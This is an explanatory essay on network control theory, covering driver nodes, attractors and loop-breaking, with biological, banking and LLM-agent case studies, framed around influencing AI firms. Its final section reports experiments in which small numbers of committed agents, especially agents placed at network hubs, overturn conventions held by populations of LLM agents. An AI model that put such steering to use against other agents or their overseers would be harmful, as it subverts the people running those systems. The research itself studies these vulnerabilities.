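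A made-up example has both features. Five identical AI firms watch one another. Let xᵢ be the share of its products that firm i tests thoroughly, and let m be the average share among the other four. Each firm's share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = m²/(m² + 0.16) − xᵢ

The first term is the share that the firm moves towards. It is 0.06 when the rivals test 10 per cent of their products and 0.5 when they test 40 per cent, and it cannot exceed 1.

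If all five firms start with the same share, they can stay at 0, 20 or 80 per cent. Only 0 and 80 per cent are attractors, to which the firms return after small disturbances. From 15 per cent, testing dwindles to nothing. From 25 per cent, it climbs to 80 without further help. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. (An attractor can also be a repeating cycle.)

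To keep the firms at 80 per cent, a regulator could stop pushing once all five had passed 20 per cent. An analyst who looked only at small changes near zero would miss this, because the first term is negligible there. The equation is then roughly dx/dt = −x, so any improvement seems to fade as soon as the pressure stops, and keeping the firms at 80 per cent seems to require permanent pressure.

The same example has a tipping point. Suppose the firms become less responsive to one another, so that the first term shrinks. As it shrinks, the higher attractor falls gradually from 80 to 40 per cent. Once the term has shrunk by a little more than a fifth, that attractor disappears and testing collapses to zero. Restoring the firms' old responsiveness doesn't bring testing back, because zero is still an attractor. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

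### Can one driver control any nonlinear network?

Linear approximations do work in some cases. Liu and Barabási give the example of balancing a stick on the palm of a hand. While the stick is nearly upright, its motion is almost linear, and Kalman's test correctly shows that moving the hand can control it, but the approximation doesn't help with picking the stick up off the floor.

In July 2011, Wang, Lai and colleagues, in *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics*, tried to get around this limit by dividing a long path between states into short steps. At each step, they replaced the nonlinear equations with a linear approximation near an intermediate state. The approximation usually gives every node an edge to itself, so one input is enough, as in Cowan and colleagues' result for linear networks. Wang and colleagues concluded that nonlinear networks are easier to control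 than linear ones, and that a single driver, placed at any node, can fully control any network in which influence runs both ways along every edge and each node has one state variable.

Sun, Cornelius and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"*, showed that the claim fails for a network of just two nodes. With one of its strengths set to a half, the second node obeys

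dx₂/dt = ½x₁² + ½x₂²

The controller acts only on the first node. Squares are never negative, so x₂ can never fall, whatever the controller does.

The step-by-step method gives the wrong answer here because it uses the linear approximation too far from where it holds. When both states are 1, x₂ is rising at a rate of 1. According to the approximation, lowering x₁ by 1.5 would make x₂ fall at a rate of 0.5, but under the exact equation x₂ would still rise, at a rate of 0.625.

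Taking smaller steps doesn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues proved that unless every node has its own input, the system can reach some nearby states only by a long detour of the kind Sun and Motter later measured. That detour carries the system out of the region where the approximation is accurate. Equilibrium points are an exception, which is why the method works for the upright stick.

Linear theory can also make control look harder than it is. A mill that affects two bakeries in fixed proportions can't steer them separately. But suppose the mill's state is x₁, and the first bakery's stock changes at the rate x₁ and the second's at the rate x₁³. Doubling x₁ for half as long has the same total effect on the first bakery and four times the effect on the second, so a single input can steer them separately. Sun and colleagues give a network of this form as an example that is controllable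 even though its linear approximation is not. The number of drivers predicted by linear theory can therefore be too low or too high for a nonlinear network.

Sun and colleagues agreed that nonlinearity can make control easier, but for a different reason. A nonlinear network may have several attractors, and once the controller has brought the network into the basin of a good one, the network stays there without further input.

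Two of the researchers Sun and colleagues had criticised later took a more cautious view. In *Control efficacy of complex networks*, Gao, Wang and Lai (2016) called a general and rigorous framework for nonlinear networks "at present not achievable". *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks* (2026) points out that methods for finding driver nodes still generally don't provide inputs that would keep nonlinear nodes on a chosen path.

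### Which nodes can restart a collapsed network?

Jiang and Lai, in the later paper *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (2019), tested whether the nodes that linear theory selects are useful in nonlinear networks. They simulated networks of plants and their pollinators, taking the links from field data but using a model for population growth. In the model, each species benefits from its partners, with diminishing returns as the partners become more abundant.

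When Jiang and Lai weakened this benefit past a tipping point, all the species collapsed almost to zero. Strengthening it again did not revive them. They then held one pollinator species at a fixed, high abundance, as a conservation programme might, and strengthened the benefit until the whole community recovered. If species i made recovery possible at a benefit of γᵢ, its score was

Rᵢ = (γ_max − γᵢ) / (γ_max − γ_min)

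where γ_max and γ_min are the highest and lowest recovery points for any pollinator in that network. The most useful species scores 1 and the least useful 0.

For comparison, they treated the same network as linear and generated 1,000 minimum driver sets. A species' linear score was the share of these sets that included it. (One network had about a trillion such sets in all.)

Across 43 networks, the correlation between the two scores was mostly negative. It was strongly positive in only one, which had six pollinators, four of them in every minimum driver set. Pollinators with many partners were usually the best at restarting the community, but the linear method gave higher scores to those with few. In a network from Tenerife, with 38 pollinators and 11 plants, the linear scores were nearly equal, although the species differed greatly in their ability to restore the community.

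Jiang and Lai did the same for parts of the yeast gene network that Liu and colleagues had studied. In a subnetwork of 81 genes, full linear control required 17 drivers. Four genes belonged to more than 80 per cent of the minimum driver sets but could not restart the network, even when the simulation kept them highly active.

A node can be a frequent driver without influencing any other node, as with applications A1 to A4 in the twelve-firm example. A regulator trying to spread a new habit from a single firm would have no reason to start with one of them.

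The comparison is less damaging to linear theory than the paper's title suggests, because the two scores measure different abilities. The linear score shows how often a node belongs to a team that can jointly bring every node to any chosen state. The other shows how well a node, acting alone, can bring the whole network back to one particular state. Jiang and Lai acknowledge that restarting a collapsed system is a special type of control and that they know of no more general one to use for the comparison. They tried only pollinators as the controlled species, and no one repeated the interventions on real plants or genes. Their formula also stretches the scores from 0 to 1 in every network, so a large gap in score may correspond to a small difference in recovery points. (They also dispute an experiment that used linear theory to predict which neurons a worm needs to move.)

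Later simulations support the finding that a few well-chosen nodes can restart a network. *Reviving collapsed plant–pollinator networks from a single species* (Baruah and Wittmann, 2024) modelled 115 networks in which species' traits could evolve. Restoring the original environment rarely revived a collapsed community, but temporarily boosting one or a few species could often revive it, even in poor conditions. Recovery was easier in nested networks, where the partners of specialist species also interact with generalists. *Network-based restoration strategies maximize ecosystem recovery* (Bhatia, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) found that ecosystems recovered best when lost species returned in order of how many connections they had.

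In pinning, a controller acts on a few nodes to pull the whole network towards a common state. *Revealing Chaotic Dependence and Degree-Structure Mechanisms in Optimal Pinning Control* (2025) found that nodes with few edges were sometimes better for this than hubs, and that the best set could change erratically as the number of controlled nodes grew. The paper leaves the extension to nonlinear networks as an open problem.

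### Breaking every loop

All these studies of collapse needed equations for how the nodes behave. Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues proved in 2013 that a controller can steer many nonlinear networks from one attractor to another using only the wiring diagram and the values that certain nodes take in the target attractor.

Kobayashi, Maeda and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Cell Fate Specification System by Key Genes Determined from Network Structure*, explain the idea with a network that has no loops. The nodes at the top receive no influence from the others, so each settles into one state. The nodes just below them then settle, and so on down to the bottom. The whole network can end up in only one state, so a network with several attractors must contain loops. (The loops must be of the reinforcing kind, in which a rise at one node eventually causes a further rise at the same node, as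 *Structure-based approach can identify driver nodes in ensembles of biologically-inspired Boolean networks* (2023) notes.)

Suppose the controller overrides at least one node in every loop, holding it at its value in the desired attractor. An overridden node no longer responds to its neighbours, so the remaining nodes behave as if there were no loops. They can settle into only one state, which must be the desired attractor. The overridden nodes form a feedback vertex set, a set of nodes whose removal leaves a network without loops.

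Liu and Barabási report that overriding a set of nodes works for every possible form of the equations if and only if the set is a feedback vertex set. The proof requires each node's state to stay within bounds and to decline when nothing replenishes it. A node that reinforces itself counts as a loop, so it must be in the set.

In *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016) added the source nodes, those with no incoming edges, to the set that must be controlled. These nodes represent outside conditions, which can determine what attractors the network has, so the controller must hold them at the right values too.

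The original twelve-firm example has no loops and F is its only source, so overriding F is enough. Suppose L1's orders for chips also influence the designer D. This new edge completes a loop from D to cloud C1, to L1 and back to D, so the controller now has to override F and any one of D, C1 or L1. The edge doesn't change the linear result. N_D is still five, and the eight minimum driver sets are the same. D and L1 are in none of those sets, but overriding either one breaks the loop. The applications no longer need their own inputs, because the controller only wants to move the firms into one of their existing joint patterns.

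Applied to real networks, this method gives very different numbers from the linear one. Zañudo and colleagues used many of the networks that Liu and colleagues had studied:

| Network | Share of nodes for full linear control | Share of nodes for reaching any attractor | Source nodes | Nodes that break loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 0.965 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| US corporate ownership | 0.820 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.002 |
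| Texas power grid | 0.325 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.001 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 0.165 | 0.367 | 0.091 | 0.276 |
| Trust among users of Slashdot | 0.045 | 0.998 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| People in a manufacturing firm | 0.013 | 0.870 | 0.013 | 0.857 |

The manufacturing firm needed one driver in the linear model, but it needs overrides on 67 of its 77 people in the nonlinear model. Gene networks now look easy to control and social networks hard, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. Zañudo and colleagues say this pattern agrees better with experiments on reprogramming cells and influencing social networks.

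The difference comes mainly from loops. In the linear model, loops reduce the number of nodes that must be controlled, because the nodes in a loop can be matched with one another, but in the nonlinear model at least one node in every loop must be overridden. The number of edges at each node is therefore no longer a good guide to how many nodes must be controlled, because nodes with the same number of edges can belong to different numbers of loops. In a network of mobile phone users, 34,973 pairs were linked in both directions. Shuffling the edges while keeping each node's edge counts left about nine such pairs, and cut the share of nodes that had to be overridden from 47 to 18 per cent.

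In a network of AI companies, each two-way partnership would create a loop, so including partnerships would tend to increase the number of companies to override, even though it reduces the number of driver nodes.

Competition has the same effect. When five firms all watch one another, any two of them form a loop, so the controller has to override four. This worst-case number is meant to work whatever the firms' equations are. With the testing equation above, holding one firm at 80 per cent is enough. The other four then climb to 80 per cent, and the controller can release the first. With twenty firms, holding one would not be enough, because the others would stall at about 3 per cent. Zañudo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model of fruit-fly development. They needed 52 overrides based on the wiring alone, but only 16 once they used the model's equations.

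Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method on living embryos of a sea squirt. The network that determines what tissue a cell becomes had 92 components and 328 edges, but five components were enough to break every loop. The team turned each of the five up or down in all 32 combinations and examined 734 embryos, treated so that their cells could not divide. They reproduced the gene activity typical of six of the seven tissues, all except muscle. When they controlled only four of the five, embryos given the same treatment developed differently from one another.

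That is good evidence for a well-mapped gene network, but companies are much harder to override. The controller has to know each chosen firm's value in the desired attractor and hold the firm there until the others settle. A regulator may be able to fix a firm's testing requirements, but probably not everything else about the firm that affects its customers. The method also can't create an attractor. If every stable pattern in an industry involves too little testing, no choice of firms to override will make better testing last, and the regulator has to change how firms respond to one another. In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha examined how well wiring alone predicts control and concluded that useful methods must combine wiring with dynamics.

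### Pushing a system into a better attractor

When the equations are known, a brief intervention may be enough. *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics* (Cornelius, Kath and Motter, 2013) describes how to find a one-time change that moves a network into the basin of a better attractor, which the network then reaches without further intervention. The change has to respect practical limits. For example, a conservation agency may be able to reduce a species' population but not increase it.

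Their method first simulates where the network would go if left alone and finds when it comes closest to the desired attractor. It then uses a linear approximation to calculate a small, permitted change to the starting state that would bring the network closer, and simulates again. It repeats this until the simulated path ends at the attractor. The controller applies only the sum of these changes, all at once. The linear approximations avoid the error in Wang and colleagues' method because the controller can aim for any point in the basin, and the method checks every step against the full nonlinear equations.

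Cornelius and colleagues tested the method on a model of a leukaemia in which certain white blood cells fail to die when they should. The model had 60 nodes, and they allowed the method to change 31 of them. Starting from 10,000 states that would have led to cancer, it found a way back to normal for 67 per cent, changing only 3.4 nodes on average. Some of the changes raised the activity of nodes that are active in cancer and inactive in the normal state, which a comparison of the two states would not have suggested.

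Aiming directly at the desired values can also fail. In a model of the New England power grid, Cornelius and colleagues simulated short circuits on transmission lines. The generators fell out of step in 43 of 92 cases. The method brought them back into step in 27 of the 43 by changing only their speeds. In one of these cases, resetting every generator to its target speed only delayed the failure, because the generators were still at the wrong points in their cycles. Similarly, a regulator could raise every firm's testing to the desired level at once, but the firms might drift back if customers still rewarded the fastest release.

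## Has the theory picked the right nodes in any real network?

An algorithm can compute a set of driver nodes from any network map, whether or not the model behind it fits the network, so the set alone is not evidence that the theory works. A correlation between the nodes the theory picks and the nodes people already had other reasons to think important is better evidence. But correlations can have other causes, and researchers who know the right answers may adjust their method until it finds them. The most convincing evidence is a confirmed intervention, in which researchers predict what acting on a particular node will do, then act on it and find that they were right.

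### Destroying a worm's neurons

The best-known confirmed intervention comes from the worm *C. elegans*. Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) described their results in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* as the first experimental evidence that control principles matter in a real complex system. Barabási, who had helped develop the theory, was on the team.

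A worm crawls backwards when touched gently near its head and forwards when touched near its tail. Biologists already knew which neurons sense the touch and which muscles move the body, so the team didn't need to search for driver nodes. They treated the touch neurons as the input nodes and the muscles as the targets, then calculated how many muscles the inputs could control independently through the wiring between them.

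Their map had 279 neurons and 95 muscles. According to the model, a healthy worm can control 89 of the 95 muscles independently. The team then deleted each of the 103 classes of neuron from the model in turn and repeated the calculation. Only nine deletions reduced the number of controllable muscles. A refined analysis that targeted the motor neurons instead of the muscles added three more classes.

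Biologists had already linked eleven of these twelve classes to movement, mostly by destroying or otherwise disabling them. For those eleven, the agreement is only a correlation, and not very surprising, since seven are the main classes of motor neuron. The twelfth was a single neuron, PDB, which nobody had linked to movement.

PDB is one of five motor neurons that carry signals to a group of seven muscles near the tail. Five neurons can carry five independent signals, so the worm can control five of the seven muscles independently. Without PDB, signals from the touch neurons still reach all seven muscles, but they pass through only four neurons, so the worm can control only four muscles independently. A simpler analysis that checked only which muscles the touch neurons can reach would therefore not have picked out PDB.

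The team also made predictions about six neurons in a class called DD, which were thought to be wired much alike. In one part of the body, 13 motor neurons serve 15 muscles, so losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 should leave the worm unable to control one of its muscles. In another part, 27 neurons serve 16 muscles, so losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 should not reduce the worm's control.

To test the predictions, the team destroyed single neurons with a laser and used automatic tracking to compare the worms' movements with those of worms given a mock operation.

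| Neuron destroyed | Predicted loss of control | Worms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Yes | 43 | Fewer deep turns towards the belly |
| DD02 | No | 52 | No significant change |
| DD03 | No | 21 | No significant change |
| DD04 | Yes | 18 | Weaker tail movements |
| DD05 | Yes | 48 | Weaker tail movements |

Worms normally make most of their deepest turns towards the belly. The share was 81.9 per cent after a mock operation and 63.8 per cent in worms without the neuron PDB. All five predictions in the table were right, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each were decided by a coin toss.

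Still, simpler guesses might have done nearly as well. PDB connects directly to two muscles, so one could reasonably expect its loss to affect movement somehow. The DD neurons are numbered from head to tail, and someone who knew only their positions might have guessed that losing one of the rear ones would affect the tail. The theory's real contribution is predicting which motor neurons the worm can do without, and the evidence for that is weaker. The team measured posture with four numbers that summarise the worm's shape. *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework*, the same team's answers to common questions about the work, points out that these numbers can miss even serious problems. Mutant worms with badly impaired signalling from all their neurons usually overlap with normal worms on these measures. The worms without DD02 or DD03 may therefore have had defects that the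 team didn't detect.

The original analysis also missed some neurons that matter. It had treated gap junctions, direct electrical contacts between cells, as edges in both directions, although current can flow only one way through them at any moment. The team suspected that this made the worm look more controllable than it is. When they left out the gap junctions, the analysis again identified all twelve classes, along with five new ones. Three of the five had known roles in movement. The other two, AVJ and PVR, had no known role in it, so they are new predictions to test. Another calculation with the same approach identified 58 pairs and 46 triplets of neurons whose joint loss should reduce control of the muscles.

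The predictions were fairly robust to errors in the map. Most of them, including the one for PDB, held after random changes to as many as 100 connections between neurons. In the manufacturing firm, reversing a single edge changed who could be a driver node, but the worm team was asking a narrower question. They had fixed the inputs and targets in advance, and asked only whether losing a neuron would reduce the number of muscles under control. An incomplete map of AI companies may be more reliable for answering that kind of question than for identifying which companies are the drivers.

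The experiments also tested only part of the theory. The team removed nodes and looked for a loss of control. They did not apply inputs at a few neurons to put the worm into a chosen posture, which anyone relying on driver nodes for control would need to do.

### Jiang and Lai's objection

Jiang and Lai had found that linear theory picked the wrong species for reviving collapsed ecosystems, and they argued that the theory could not have predicted what the worm's neurons do. They calculated that full control of the worm's neurons and muscles takes 101 driver nodes. The worm has only 86 sensory neurons, so a separate input to each of them would not be enough. They also generated 1,000 minimum driver sets and found that an average muscle cell was in about 40 per cent of them, compared with 21 to 23 per cent for the various types of neuron. They called this biologically meaningless, because neurons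 send signals to muscles and not the other way round.

These results don't contradict the worm team's predictions, because they concern a different question. Yan and colleagues never said the touch neurons could control every cell, and they calculated that six muscles would lack independent control. Muscles are at the end of the chain, like the applications in the twelve-firm example, so they can often be driver nodes without influencing any neurons.

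Jiang and Lai also counted the routes from sensory neurons to motor neurons. They found between a million and a hundred million routes of seven steps or fewer to each motor neuron, so they saw no reason to think any motor neuron was special. But these counts don't show how many independent signals can reach the muscles. If a million routes to a group of muscles all pass through the same four neurons, the muscles can receive only four independent signals.

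Nonlinearity is a more serious problem. Neurons respond to signals in a highly nonlinear way, but the calculation used a linear approximation. The worm team had defended this the year before Jiang and Lai's paper appeared, arguing that if the linear approximation is controllable along a particular path of states, so is the real system. They acknowledged that if the approximation is not controllable, the real system may still be. The predictions about PDB, DD04 and DD05 are all that the worm will lose some control, which the theorem doesn't cover. The mathematics therefore can't justify these predictions, and the case for them rests on the laser experiments, as the team also says.

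### Proteins, disease genes and drugs

In *Controllability analysis of the directed human protein interaction network identifies disease genes* (2016), Vinayagam, Gibson and colleagues applied the theory to a network whose nodes are 6,339 human proteins and whose edges are the 34,813 interactions between them. They deleted each protein in turn and called it indispensable if N_D rose, neutral if N_D stayed the same and dispensable if N_D fell. The indispensable proteins correspond to the deletion-critical firms in the twelve-firm example.

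About 21 per cent of the proteins were indispensable, and these proteins correlated with disease genes and drug targets. Nobody had altered a protein because the theory picked it and then seen a disease start or stop.

Uneven research could produce the same pattern. Once biologists connect a protein with a disease, they study it more closely and discover more of its interactions, which changes its position in the map. Liu and Barabási cite an estimate that the available maps cover less than 20 per cent of all potential interactions between human proteins, which leaves plenty of room for this bias. Drug companies also tend to target proteins that are already well understood. Similarly, the best-known AI companies have the most reported deals, so a measure based on reported deals could seem to confirm their importance.

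*Critical controllability in proteome-wide protein interaction network integrating transcriptome* (Ishitsuka, Akutsu and Nacher, 2016) reports an association between a gene's role in control and lethality, meaning whether an organism dies without the gene. Lethality is a better measure than a list of drug targets because it shows what happens when a gene is missing. But the study compared the genes identified by the theory with genes already recorded as essential, so this result is also a correlation.

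The plain list of driver nodes is often too long to be useful. *Control Analysis of Protein-Protein Interaction Network Reveals Potential Regulatory Targets for MYCN*, a search for ways to influence a cancer-related gene, found that a minimum set of drivers for a network of 11,584 proteins contained 5,436 of them, or 47 per cent. It concluded that the set gave little information about which proteins to target.

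Target control can give shorter lists of nodes. *In-silico personalized protein–protein interaction networks prioritize candidate compounds for glioblastoma* applies it to an aggressive brain cancer. Often no drug exists for the proteins a tumour most depends on, so the method looks for upstream proteins that existing drugs can act on. A regulator without authority over a foreign model provider might similarly try to influence it through its cloud supplier. The method then ranks candidate drugs. To confirm the ranking, the highly ranked drugs would have to work better against the tumours than others do, and through the mechanism predicted from the network.

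The sea squirt experiment described earlier came closer to real steering than any of these studies, but the researchers chose its five genes by finding a feedback vertex set, not by matching. Its success therefore supports the idea that a network's wiring can show where to intervene, but not that driver nodes are the right places.

### Which banks are the drivers?

Banks resemble AI companies more closely than neurons or proteins do, because they choose their own partners and adapt to new rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, some researchers began to ask which banks an authority would have to influence to steer all the others.

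In a lending network, an edge can run from lender to borrower, and a bank's state can be its willingness to lend. A bank that has trouble borrowing will probably lend less itself, so influence passes along the edges. Three researchers applied the method to e-MID, an Italian electronic market for loans between banks, using data from 1999 to 2009. Driver banks consistently had fewer connections than the average bank. In the early 2000s, only 10 to 25 per cent of the top lenders were drivers. The share rose quickly when the crisis began and total lending fell, but stayed well below 100 per cent.

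The number of drivers depends on how long a period the network covers. *Characterizing relationships between primary miners in Ethereum by analyzing on-chain transactions* (2020), a cryptocurrency paper that reviews the banking research, reports that fewer than 10 per cent of banks in one part of the European lending market had to be controlled when the period was long enough. This fits the theory, because a longer period includes more loans and denser networks usually need fewer drivers. But a lender may no longer have any influence over a bank that repaid its loan months ago, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean that the market is easier to steer.

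The three researchers also studied TARGET2, a system through which European banks paid one another about €2.3 trillion a day. Each edge was a flow of payments, and each node's state was a bank's readiness to pay on time. Among 691 participants, they saw no clear relationship between a bank's centrality and whether it was a driver. They had to assume that one bank's influence on another was proportional to the value of the payments between them.

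Research on Chinese interbank lending from 2008 to 2014 similarly found that the drivers were often neither the largest banks nor the best connected. The researchers presented the drivers' higher control centrality as validation. But control centrality, which measures how much of a network one node can control, comes from the same linear theory used to identify the drivers. The agreement shows that the two calculations are consistent, but it doesn't show that either describes how banks behave.

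All these banking results are computed sets. *Quantifying the importance of firms by means of reputation and network control* also computes its ranking of firms by control contribution, using 10,000 randomly sampled driver sets from a network of company ownership. Driver nodes tend to avoid hubs in many kinds of network, so the method would probably have picked less connected banks whatever their real influence. The banking results therefore don't show that small banks have hidden power.

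A central bank could test the idea by offering cheap funding to some driver banks and to similar banks that are rarely drivers, then comparing how lending changed in the rest of the market. No regulator appears to have done this, or to have used driver nodes to decide which banks to supervise. Central bankers knew about the method, since one of the three researchers worked at the Bank of England and had helped oversee TARGET2 at the European Central Bank. But in 2013 the three judged that the theory was probably not ready for use in policy. The special rules for systemically important banks rely on measures such as size and connections rather than driver nodes.

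The researchers' example suggests another reason why regulators might not need driver nodes. They imagined an authority that wants every bank to keep its capital above a certain level while interfering with as few banks as possible. But inputs at a minimum set of driver nodes might get the banks above that level and still not keep them there. Banking authorities usually set a minimum capital level for all the banks they supervise, which gives them an input at every node.

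## Can a few agents steer a population of AI agents?

Nobody has tested driver nodes on real banks or AI companies, but researchers can test similar ideas on running AI agents. They can decide which agents exchange messages, make some of them stick to one answer, and record how the others respond. They can also repeat the experiment hundreds of times, which a central bank could not do with real banks.

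### How agents form a convention

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had AI agents based on large language models (LLMs) play the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions arise. A population usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five turns and an instruction to maximise its own score, but not the fact that the agent belonged to a population.

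The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the whole population came to use a single letter, although Llama 2 took longer than the others. Llama 3 populations also reached agreement when they had 200 agents, and when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

Some letters won more often than others. When agents could use the whole alphabet, they nearly always started with A, and the population settled on A. But a population could also favour a letter that its agents had not favoured individually. When the only choices were Q and M, all four models picked each letter about half the time on their first turn. Yet M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. (It won 26 of 40 with Claude, which could be chance.)

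Ashery and colleagues traced this preference to the third turn. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45 per cent. This made M slightly more common, so agents that played it were more likely to match, and an agent that had just succeeded almost always repeated its letter.

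### How many agents can overturn it?

Once all the agents use the same letter, that convention is usually an attractor. Ashery and colleagues tested how hard it is to dislodge such a convention by starting populations in full agreement and adding committed agents, which always played the other letter. In control terms, they overrode some of the nodes.

| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
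|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With too few committed agents, the population stayed in a mixed state. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure, so Q was not an attractor for them. The figures are rough, since each comes from three to ten runs, and the Llama 3 agents remembered only three turns instead of five. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

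The wiring can't explain the differences between models, because any agent could meet any other in all four populations. For 24 such agents, the matching method would give one driver node, and breaking every loop would require overriding at least 23 agents. In the experiments, the number needed ranged from 0 to 16. How many agents a controller needs therefore depends heavily on how the model responds to its recent history, which a wiring diagram doesn't show.

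### Position, number and persistence

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper alternative to running thousands of live agents in games with two words to choose from. The team recorded how likely GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B were to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate agents. The simulations closely matched smaller experiments with live models.

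Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same recordings to simulate 10,000 agents on two networks, one with a few large hubs and one in which most agents had four or five neighbours. They measured how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention, depending on their positions in the network.

| Network | Position of the committed agents | Median share of agents needed | Their share of all connections |
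|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Uneven | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Uneven | Fewest neighbours | 34.9% | 17% |
| Nearly even | Hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Fewest neighbours | 15.4% | 13% |

Starting with hubs required the fewest committed agents in every case, even though driver nodes' tendency to avoid hubs would suggest the opposite. The last column, calculated from the number of neighbours agents have in these networks, suggests why. Committed agents needed about the same share of the connections wherever they were. Each turn used a randomly chosen connection, so an agent with 55 neighbours took part in about twelve times as many conversations as one with four or five, and seems to have had about twelve times the influence. The medians combine four models and many pairs of words, so these shares may not match in every case.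 If they do, limiting how many messages each agent can exchange would remove much of the hubs' advantage.

The results also vary widely around the medians. Between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn some of Llama 3.1's weaker conventions. Some other conventions changed only when every agent was committed.

An agent's position in the network seems to matter much less when the agent can change its mind. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss subjects such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. In the classic model of opinion formation, agents repeatedly average their neighbours' views, and the group ends up at the average of its starting opinions, weighted by each agent's centrality. That model correctly predicted whether the agents would end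 up for, neutral or against in only 32 per cent of cases, no better than guessing. Groups tended to drift against bitcoin and in favour of veganism. A well-connected agent that started with a different view had no reliable way to stop this, because its own view could drift too.

The weights that agents gave one another predicted how quickly they came to agree. Disagreement halved in about ln 2 / (−ln|λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, by absolute value, of the matrix of these weights. If λ₂ is 0.9, disagreement halves about every 6.6 rounds.

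In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), 16 Gemini agents played the naming game with three neighbours each. Agents that linked different parts of the network matched their partners less often than agents in tightly knit neighbourhoods. More rival letters also stayed in use in centralised networks than in decentralised ones.

A few agents that never change their estimates may not be able to steer a population that is judging facts. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small open-weight models revised the probability they gave to a claim after hearing another agent's estimate. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, up to a tenth of the agents always gave the claim a probability of 95 per cent, whether or not it was true. These persistent agents moved the population's average by at most 15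 percentage points. If the other agents had averaged their estimates with those of random partners, they would have closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between their average and 95 per cent in the same 30 rounds.

Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents fragment a population instead of capturing it, since consensus became much rarer when they were present. With Llama 3.1, the share of runs reaching consensus fell from 100 per cent to zero. But the drop may partly reflect the definition of consensus as a standard deviation below 0.12. If the committed agents are included in that calculation, a population would fail the test even if the other 90 per cent agreed exactly on a probability, as long as it was below 0.55. The small shift in the average is better evidence that the other agents were hard to steer.

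The difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict between Dhayalkar's results and those from the naming game. Agents in the naming game earn points only by matching each other, so a persistent minority gives them a reason to switch. Dhayalkar's agents had no such reward, and the models already favored certain answers to factual questions.

### When all the agents share a model

In these experiments, changing the model usually had a larger effect than changing the network. Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 live agents connected as a ring, a star, a small-world network or a complete network. Changing the network moved the final probability the agents gave to false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

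A shared model matters more as the population grows. In small populations, a few chance early matches can decide which word the agents adopt, but their effect averages out in large ones. Flint and colleagues found that above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The agents don't all act identically, because they have different memories, but they respond to those memories in the same way. A provider that changed the model could therefore change every agent's behaviour without controlling any individual agent. In that sense, the provider can be the effective node to control, because the model is an input common to the whole population. For an open-weight model, whoever runs the copies has this power.

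Steering a population towards a chosen outcome is hard because testing one agent at a time may not reveal what the population will do. When choosing between "her" and "his", all four models made nearly the same first choices, yet populations of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on "his". Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay".

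The people who connect the agents and write their instructions also control inputs that reach many agents at once. Passaro and colleagues found that changing the network changed which word won in only 2 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. In one of these, GPT-4o populations settled on "she" when every agent could meet every other, but usually on "he" when each agent had only four neighbours. Wording had larger effects in Dhayalkar's simulations. When agents stated their estimates assertively instead of neutrally, the average final probability for one Qwen model fell from 0.76 to 0.48.

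Each of these populations ran on a single model, so they can't show how much influence one provider would have over a mixed population. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups that combined different models. When the agents were arranged around a hub, the group's performance depended mainly on the hub's model. A provider that supplies few of the agents might therefore still have a large influence if its model runs the agent that coordinates the others.

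### What control theorists have proved

These findings are experimental. *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* proves a theorem about a network of models answering a question together, in which each model is right, wrong or unsure. Under certain conditions, the state in which every model is right is an attractor, so a small enough share of errors dies out. The theorem doesn't specify how small. It has three main assumptions:

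- A model that is right never changes its answer while all its neighbours are right.
- A model that is wrong or unsure has some chance of becoming right when nearly all its neighbours are.
- When wrong and unsure models are rare, connections to them are rare too.

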